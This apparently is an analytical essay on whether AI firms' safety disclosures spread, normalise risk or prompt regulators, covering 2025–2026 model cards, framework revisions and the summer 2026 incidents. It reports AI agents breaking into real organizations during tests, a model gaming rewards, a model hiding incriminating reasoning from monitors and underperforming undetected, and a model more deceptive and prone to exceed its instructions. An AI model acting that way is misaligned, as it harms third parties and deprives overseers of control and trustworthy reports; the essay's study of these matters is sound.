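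Most software flaws can also be fixed once someone understands them, and the finder can try the attack again to check the patch. If a model is less honest under pressure, its developer may not know how to make it honest, and may struggle to tell whether a change in training has helped. Publicity can't speed up a fix that nobody knows how to make. It could still persuade the firm to restrict the model or delay the next one, but those steps cost far more than a patch.

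Disclosures also differ in how much they could help attackers. A detailed report of a software flaw is close to a set of instructions, whereas a statement that a model sometimes misleads its users gives an attacker almost nothing to use, so there is usually less reason to keep it secret. A working method for getting past a model's weapons filters is much more like a software flaw, because it is specific, an outsider can find it, and the firm can often block it by updating the filters. A private report with a deadline makes good sense for that kind of disclosure.

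The racial gap in OpenAI's child-safety classifier falls in between. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and had no fix ready, but the gap is measurable, and the company could try to reduce it. OpenAI would face some of the pressure that a deadline puts on a software vendor if it set a target and a date, and let an outside body with lawful access to suitable images repeat the test.

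## Do rival AI firms follow a candid one?

It is easier to check whether AI firms copy each other's candour than how their customers react, because anyone can see which firms have published a card. In 2025, several leading developers released models with no card, a late one or a thin one, and critics attacked them for it. In the summer of 2026, one firm's disclosure led a rival to search its own records and publish what it found, but two other firms said nothing until journalists had the story.

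### Missing and late cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this seemed to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, in a G7 code of conduct the same year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the White House, Google had agreed to publish a report with every major release that went beyond the state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

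Google replied that a report was "forthcoming". About three weeks after the launch, it published a six-page document that one AI governance expert called "meager", and a longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google had called the March version a preview and promised a fuller report with the final one. The lawmakers asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Otherwise, a firm could delay its model card for as long as it called the model a preview.

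OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its web research tool, weeks after releasing the tool. It then said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, because the model was "not a frontier model" and some other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers complained that it was short and lacked detail.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. xAI later published a model card, dated August 20.

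### What criticism and excuses reveal

People don't usually call a company reckless for skipping something nobody expects of it, so the criticism is evidence that a safety norm already existed by 2025. Marks's complaint is especially relevant because he worked for a competitor, though that also gave him a reason to make xAI look bad.

The firms' replies may be better evidence than the complaints. Google said that its report was on the way, and later that it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't the kind of model that needed a report, and so more or less accepted that some models do. Neither company claimed that it was free to publish nothing about its most powerful models.

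But these firms had also made written promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found the failures "particularly disappointing" for that reason. Breaking a promise attracts criticism even when there is no wider norm. xAI hadn't publicly joined the White House pledge, but it had signed the one in Seoul, so its case doesn't show whether the criticism came from a broken promise or a wider norm.

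A norm also has to penalise firms that don't publish. Suppose a full card costs a firm $2 million in staff time and bad press, while publishing nothing is free. Only firms that already wanted to publish will do so, perhaps because their customers value the cards. If criticism raises the cost of not publishing to $3 million, reluctant firms will publish too. The best test of whether a norm exists is therefore whether reluctant firms publish.

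Google and xAI both seem to have given way reluctantly. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had grown from six pages to at least 20 by late 2025, and xAI went from no card to a short one. But neither firm seems to have suffered much for waiting. Google had its model on the market for three weeks without a card, and xAI for more than a month. The lawmakers' letter carried no penalty. A firm rushing to beat its rivals might accept a few weeks of bad press at every launch.

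Evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret because California's SB 53 is now in force. When xAI published extensive documentation for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it may have been responding to its critics, the law or both.

### Comparing the cards

Readers often compare cards by length, but length doesn't measure candour. One thread in July 2026 counted 319 pages for Anthropic's Fable 5, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3.

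The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, made a more useful comparison in late 2025. It looked for four kinds of danger in the documents of eight developers and noted the pages on which each one appeared. Counting those pages gives this result:

| Danger | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba |
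|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Mentioned, without methods or scope | None |
| Hacking | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | Described briefly | None |
| AI that does AI research | 12 | 9 | 3 | None | None | None |
| Deception and misalignment | 65 | 6 | 2 | 2 | None | None |

The table also helps explain why page counts mislead. Anthropic's 12 pages on weapons included no tests of chemical risk, while Google covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons in three pages. Google also put some of its findings in a separate technical report, which had four more pages on AI research. Those would bring Google's total to seven, close to OpenAI's nine. Readers had to find a research paper for the methods behind Google's tests of deception.

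Cards can also be long for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic's September 2026 card had about forty pages of benchmark results. OpenAI has sometimes kept a card short by referring readers to an earlier card, where they can still find the safeguards described. Gemini 3 came out months before the other two models in the July count, so its card described a less capable system.

A better measure is whether the firm explains, for each danger, how it tested the model, what it found, what it compared the result with and what it decided to do. On weapons and hacking, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave scores and something to compare them with, so their reports differed much less in substance than in length. There was a real gap on misalignment, where Anthropic had examined the inside of the model for signs that it was only pretending to behave well and had brought in outside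 testers to repeat some of its work.

The Chinese developers' limited reporting weakens the claim that candour spreads. American firms had been publishing long cards for more than two years, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported almost nothing on these four dangers, though Z.ai did state that it ran its final safety tests on the version it released. All three companies may have run tests without publishing them. DeepSeek and Z.ai also let anyone download their models, so outsiders can do many of the tests themselves, but that doesn't reveal what the developer knew when it decided to release. The comparison doesn't cover the newer models that all three have released since.

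In 2025, critics of missing cards mainly targeted firms that had signed pledges. This suggests that the norm of publishing cards had much less force outside a group of developers, most of them American.

### Nearly half a million model cards

Far more developers publish on Hugging Face. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, limitations or something similar, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance. Nearly all of the empty sections still had the template's placeholder asking for information.

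That leaves 9,668 cards, or about 2% of the total, that described any risk. In a collection of 32,111 cards from October 2022, the share was at least 13%. The share fell sharply while the number of cards grew 14-fold in under two years.

Copying explains much of this. In 2024, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model tend to reuse its card. The number of distinct risk sections rose from 322 to 2,672, so more people were writing their own, though many more were still copying.

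Developers who did write about risk concentrated on bias and technical failures. Deliberate misuse made up only 4% of the risks they mentioned, but 22% of the harms in a database of real AI incidents.

Most of these developers have little in common with OpenAI or Google. Many are individuals or small teams, and no journalist will ask why their card is blank. Chae and colleagues found safety fields in most of the cards for the site's most popular models. The two studies used different methods, but together they suggest that developers copy the format easily and fill it in mainly when they expect someone to read it.

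### From OpenAI's disclosure to Google's

The clearest case of one AI firm following another began with an incident rather than a system card. In the summer of 2026, four leading developers disclosed that models had, during cybersecurity tests, broken into the systems of real organizations that were not part of the tests.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for an attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

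The other disclosures came more slowly:

| Firm | Date of disclosure | What outsiders already knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent on July 16 |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Apparently nothing |
| OpenAI, about further incidents | By August 5 | The UK's AISI published its own report on some of them |
| Meta | August 5 | The Information, a news site, had reported the incident |
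| Google | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal had asked about the incidents |

Anthropic's review is unusually good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure influenced a rival, because Anthropic gave the disclosure as its reason for the review and commended OpenAI for publishing. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without the review the public might never have heard of them.

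OpenAI's disclosure may also have helped Google and Meta indirectly. Anthropic's three incidents all involved tests supplied by Irregular, a security company that also worked for the other firms. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault in the tests until the review found it, and Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July and has since fixed the problem. If those dates are right, OpenAI's announcement prompted a search that uncovered a fault affecting its competitors too, and the warning reached them within days.

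One report conflicts with this account. *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts Irregular's warning to Google in May. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) puts it at the end of July, which better fits Irregular's and Anthropic's statements. If Google had known since May, it kept quiet for four months, and OpenAI's disclosure played no part in how Google found out.

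Even counting from the later date, Google said nothing for about seven weeks. Constantin (2026) stressed in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the labs had all learned of the same problem but disclosed it separately. The fix spread faster than the news because Irregular could correct its tests for every customer at once, while each customer decided for itself what to tell the public.

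### Would they have disclosed anyway?

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing than its announcement might suggest. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it, so it might soon have identified OpenAI as the source. Disclosing first let OpenAI give its own account. Anthropic was therefore following a disclosure that OpenAI might have had to make eventually, and Anthropic might have started the same review if Hugging Face had named OpenAI instead.

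OpenAI was also under pressure to say more. At a press event on July 23, journalists questioned its president, Greg Brockman, who replied that the company was still investigating. The next day, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, calling for a fuller account. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in late August. It had promised such a report, but the demands probably made it harder to publish a brief one.

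Press attention could also explain part of Anthropic's behaviour. After July 21, reporters had an obvious reason to ask whether the same thing had happened at other labs. Once Anthropic had informed Irregular and the affected organizations, any of them might have told the press. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations of more than $1 trillion. Investors would probably be angrier about an incident they learned of after buying shares.

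These motives better explain why Anthropic published its findings than why it began the review. There was no sign that any outsider knew of the three incidents, so Anthropic could have waited until a reporter asked about them. OpenAI's disclosure seems more likely than not to have caused the review, though a conscientious engineer who had read only Hugging Face's post might have suggested one too.

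Anthropic also benefited somewhat from going second. Its post listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and most made Anthropic look better. For example, Anthropic had found the problem itself, and its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. A comparison like this gives a rival a selfish reason to disclose, as long as its own news is less bad.

Meta and Google fit the press explanation much better. According to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Meta confirmed its incident after The Information had reported it, and promised a full retrospective. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson attributed the breach to a mistake by Irregular and compared it with the incidents other firms had already disclosed. That comparison is a small sign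 that the risk was coming to seem normal, since by the third announcement a firm could describe a break-in as something that had happened to other firms too.

Google said the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. But Anthropic had already disclosed an incident in which its model stopped for the same reason. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding needn't cause harm or point to a wider pattern to be worth sharing, 凤凰网科技 reported. By September, two leading firms were applying or proposing a broader disclosure standard than Google's, but Google did not accept it.

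Outsiders had noticed the gap. In a post from early August, collected in Willison (2026), *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, the programmer joked that Google needed to catch up with its rivals. When the news came out, TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported in its headline that Google had "kept it quiet for months". Unraveling is supposed to start this way, with people treating silence as a sign of bad news. But suspicion alone didn't make Google speak, which it did only after a reporter found out.

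Business customers could push firms towards candour or away from it. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing an AI supplier. This helps candid firms only if buyers are just as wary of firms that won't answer questions.

OpenAI's candor also had limits. It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In September, independent researchers reported two more episodes involving OpenAI's agents, both dating back to May, and described one of them as undisclosed. Willison also records that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorized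 activity by OpenAI's agents. A rival that copied OpenAI would disclose a good deal, but outsiders would still find things it had left out.

### Evaluators inside the firms

By autumn, the two firms that had disclosed first were letting outsiders look for problems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

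OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other organizations about a month later. It had probably begun negotiating before it saw Anthropic's announcement, because a month is a short time to negotiate four agreements. Both firms had turned to METR in July, when OpenAI was arranging the Hugging Face analysis and Anthropic was discussing a review of its own incidents. The shock of that month may have led both firms to act in similar ways without either copying the other. If Google, Meta or xAI gave evaluators similar access without having had a crisis of its own, that would be better evidence of a norm.

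In the summer's disclosures, each firm chose where to look and what to report. Embedded evaluators could fix this weakness, but how much they fix depends on the terms they work under. OpenAI's assessors, for example, work within an agreed scope. METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages about the Hugging Face incident, but their scope was one week in July, so they couldn't report what OpenAI's agents had done in May.

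## Do firms release riskier models once the risk is disclosed?

If publishing a risk makes it seem normal, we would expect a developer that has disclosed the same risk in several system cards to start releasing models it would once have held back, or to release them with weaker precautions.

### The launches since 2019

The table lists the main decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, with each risk as the company described it at the time.

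| Date | Model | Risk disclosed | Safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Fake news, spam and impersonation (no rating) | Largest version held back | Released in four stages, ending in November |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Help with weapons and hacking before safeguards (no rating) | About six months of safety work, including training to refuse | Released |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Might cross the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Filters on weapons requests, tighter security for the model's files | Released |
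| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "High" for biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Filters and monitoring | Released |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First "High" for hacking, as a precaution | Monitoring, vetted access for advanced security work | Released |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finds and exploits serious flaws | Selected partners only | Withheld from the public |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | From 5.1, risk from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low" | Filters on Fable, vetted users for Mythos | Fable released, Mythos restricted |
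| June and July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | "High" for hacking | Stronger filters | Limited to approved customers, then released |
| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" for hacking | Some work paused, stricter isolation, monitoring for misconduct | Released September 3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | More deceptive than its predecessor and likelier to exceed its instructions | Judged inadequate | Not released |

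The disclosed dangers have grown. OpenAI once held back a model because people might use it to write fake news, and it now sells one that it rates "Critical" for hacking. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were each their developer's first model to reach a new level of its own framework, and each went on sale to the public within days of the announcement. So far, firms have added safeguards when a model reached a new level, but none has permanently withheld a model for that reason.

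GPT-2 is a poor example of normalization, though, because OpenAI had some evidence for relaxing its caution. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, and when it released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Why a higher rating can go with a lower risk

Since OpenAI's ratings leave out safeguards, the remaining risk depends on how much the safeguards stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for one layer of safeguards. In tests of tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Even if each success with Astra did three times as much damage as one with Sol, the expected damage per attempt would fall by more than a third.

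But attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and about a 59% chance against Astra. If a successful attack on Astra did three times as much damage as one on Sol, Astra would be the more dangerous model over ten attempts. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, might catch someone who keeps trying.

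The evidence on Astra's own conduct is also mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets that the model was supposed to leave alone. Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors check, and it could do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers pushed it to.

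On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. This evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether OpenAI accepted more residual risk with Astra than with Sol.

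The evidence would be stronger if a firm treated the same residual risk less cautiously than before, for example by dropping a precaution without learning anything to suggest the risk was lower, or if it moved a threshold just as a model reached it.

The launches contain little sign of the first. A "High" rating was news in July 2025 and had become routine a year later, but OpenAI says that it has strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work itself uses. People may pay less attention to the label, but the precautions behind it seem to have grown. (A watchdog group did allege that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required.)

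### Rules that changed as models approached them

There is more evidence that firms move their thresholds, or the safeguards attached to them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect the model's files against theft by employees with access to the systems that process them. The change may have been realistic, since a trusted insider is very hard to stop. But the timing is what one would expect if Anthropic had found it couldn't meet the original standard.

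Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. It was training Mythos Preview that month. Yet in April it withheld the model from the public, and it wrote in the card that its policy hadn't required this.

OpenAI has changed how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the post-safeguard rating was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the post-safeguard rating. A "High" or "Critical" model now needs safeguards that, in the company's judgement, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard.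 Outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have passed the old test, because OpenAI no longer publishes a post-safeguard rating.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the document at all.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

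There is some logic to this, because strict filters on one model prevent less harm once criminals can use another that is unguarded. But every firm that follows can make the same argument, and each may be right that its own release adds little risk. After several such releases, the industry could have weaker safeguards than any one firm would have chosen. The required announcement would alert critics, but other firms would also learn from it that the standard had dropped. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause for Astra, since it justified that release by the strength of its own safeguards.

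On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, which invites suspicion because it had said eleven days earlier that Astra might be "Critical", the top level. So far, though, the changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly add requirements, such as stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also later rated Astra "Critical" under the existing definition, when it could have looked for a narrower reading.

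It is less clear who will apply the new rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Weaker promises that firms didn't mention

These examples could be unrepresentative. For a broader view, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted a change as material if it altered any of six things:

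- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how binding it is
- what the firm will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

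| What the firm's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Something of that general kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were silent, combines the second and third rows.

Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised text refers only to "historical rates", although Google's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number, a firm can more easily argue that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

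Anthropic's February revision made 86 material changes, and the company's account of the revision did not mention 27 of them. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Hacking had been on that list, and two months after the revision Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter measure, firms made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of the total.

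The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and no other person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether a firm had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 30% is more dependable than the 64%. A weaker promise may also be harmless, for instance if the firm has found a better test.

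Still, this is fairly good evidence that written standards slip, though much weaker evidence that disclosure is the cause. If years of frank system cards had made everyone comfortable with the risks, firms would have little reason to keep quiet about loosening their rules. Their silence might mean that they still expect objections. Zhu doesn't infer any motive, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

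Zhu proposes requiring firms to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published such a copy for five of its revisions, but not for the large revision in February.

### The models that firms held back

The strongest evidence against normalization is that firms slowed down several times in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the partial pause on Astra, because the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Before Astra came out, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a limited group would get the model's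 strongest hacking abilities.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that the slowdown might be the first by a leading lab because of what its own AI could do. GPT-2 is an earlier example. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records what is arguably another. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model because it planned to let anyone download it and couldn't take it back afterwards. OpenAI released the model a month later.

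Anthropic was slower to admit to a pause. In mid-August it maintained that its most capable models didn't require one if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents.

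Anthropic also described two earlier interruptions. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Public alarm about the summer's incidents can't explain either interruption, because both came well before those incidents.

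OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of these decisions. The company had planned an October release and confirmed the cancellation on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and accurately reported what it had done. In this case, comparing a model with its predecessor stopped a release rather than allowing risk to rise gradually.

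Jackson argues against seeing the cancelled launch as one more advertisement, saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI did limit its losses by keeping the underlying model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Experts mostly approved of the cancellation but worried that the company itself had made the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed a company's willingness to stop a release but wanted independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing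 down, "the less change we see". Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but called it "idiotic" to rely on firms to keep doing so, because a competitor might use the delay to get ahead.

### Did published thresholds cause the pauses?

A safety framework could explain these decisions if firms had promised in advance to stop at a certain point. That is true of only one of the five main cases:

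| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | Its hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers (June) | A request from the US government | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (July and August) | Break-ins during tests | No |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra (August) | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Yes |
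| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results on two alignment tests | No |

The GPT-5.6 case shows that a delay need not come from the firm's own caution. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers before they could use it. OpenAI had rated the model "High", and its framework allowed it to release models at that level with safeguards.

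The threshold very likely changed how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold. On August 7, the day OpenAI decided Astra might have crossed that threshold, it began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It had previously required this only for training and tests. The Hugging Face incident had happened weeks earlier, so it can't explain why the monitoring expanded that day.

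It is harder to say whether publishing the threshold mattered. A conscientious firm could follow a private rule, but publication made this one more awkward to ignore because reporters and employees could quote it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone.

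The other cases show a gap in the frameworks. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, so a model that is only less honest about its work doesn't cross one. GMX reported that in July OpenAI had also paused internal use of a new model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions, again a problem of conduct. Barez noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Unless the company publishes a pass mark for such tests, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

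## Do regulators act on what AI firms admit?

A regulator can demand evidence for claims in a system card that other readers have to take on trust. It can also delay a release or take the firm to court. American officials did all three in 2026, but usually in response to a private conversation or a break-in, and rarely in response to something in a card.

### The bank meeting about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank chiefs about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at short notice.

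The meeting was probably a response to Anthropic's private briefings rather than to its launch disclosure. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with officials before the launch. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) cites a source who said the company had also briefed senior officials and industry figures on its own initiative. Most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, which made it easier to gather them quickly, but officials are unlikely to have read a card of more than 200 pages and arranged the meeting on the same day.

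Publication probably mattered more abroad. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Finance ministers and central bankers then gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Most European regulators hadn't been able to test the model, and some complained that they hadn't been kept informed. They had to rely largely on Anthropic's public statements and the news, which by then included the Washington bank meeting, so the private briefing may have influenced the foreign reaction too.

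American banks were also better able to act on the warning. Officials encouraged them to run Mythos on their own systems and look for weaknesses, but didn't describe any specific threat, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing it. Some European firms had heard the warning but didn't have access to Mythos. An executive at one European bank said, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious", but thought it was too early to know.

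The government was now urging large banks to use the product, which was awkward for anyone who suspected a marketing stunt. But the government was hardly promoting Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

Officials mostly relied on persuasion that month. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she didn't think there was a framework for governing such models. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, worried that rules might address the wrong problems if written too early, or come after things were out of control. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". If he was right, Anthropic withheld Mythos partly by arrangement with the government.

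### Why OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6

By June the White House had gone beyond persuasion and ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds. It eased the restrictions around the start of July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Officials were worried that advanced models could find software flaws for foreign militaries or intelligence services to exploit. OpenAI agreed, and officials tested the model, discussed it with the company's executives and cleared it for a full launch on July 9.

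OpenAI postponed the model at the request of the government, which feared the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's public warning in April may have contributed by making this issue urgent in Washington. But officials who can test a model themselves need its card much less.

The delay also suggests that these officials hadn't come to see the risk as normal, since OpenAI's own framework would have allowed the release. Yet Astra went on sale in September with a higher published rating than GPT-5.6, which suggests that the published rating didn't determine whether officials intervened. Astra's release doesn't mean that they had stopped worrying, because they may have examined it privately beforehand.

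OpenAI said this kind of government access shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. In June, President Trump signed an executive order meant to create a more regular process, in which developers can voluntarily share a model with the government 30 days before release. When testing is private, outsiders can't learn what officials found or why they approved a model unless the officials publish their reasons.

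### What SB 53 made compulsory

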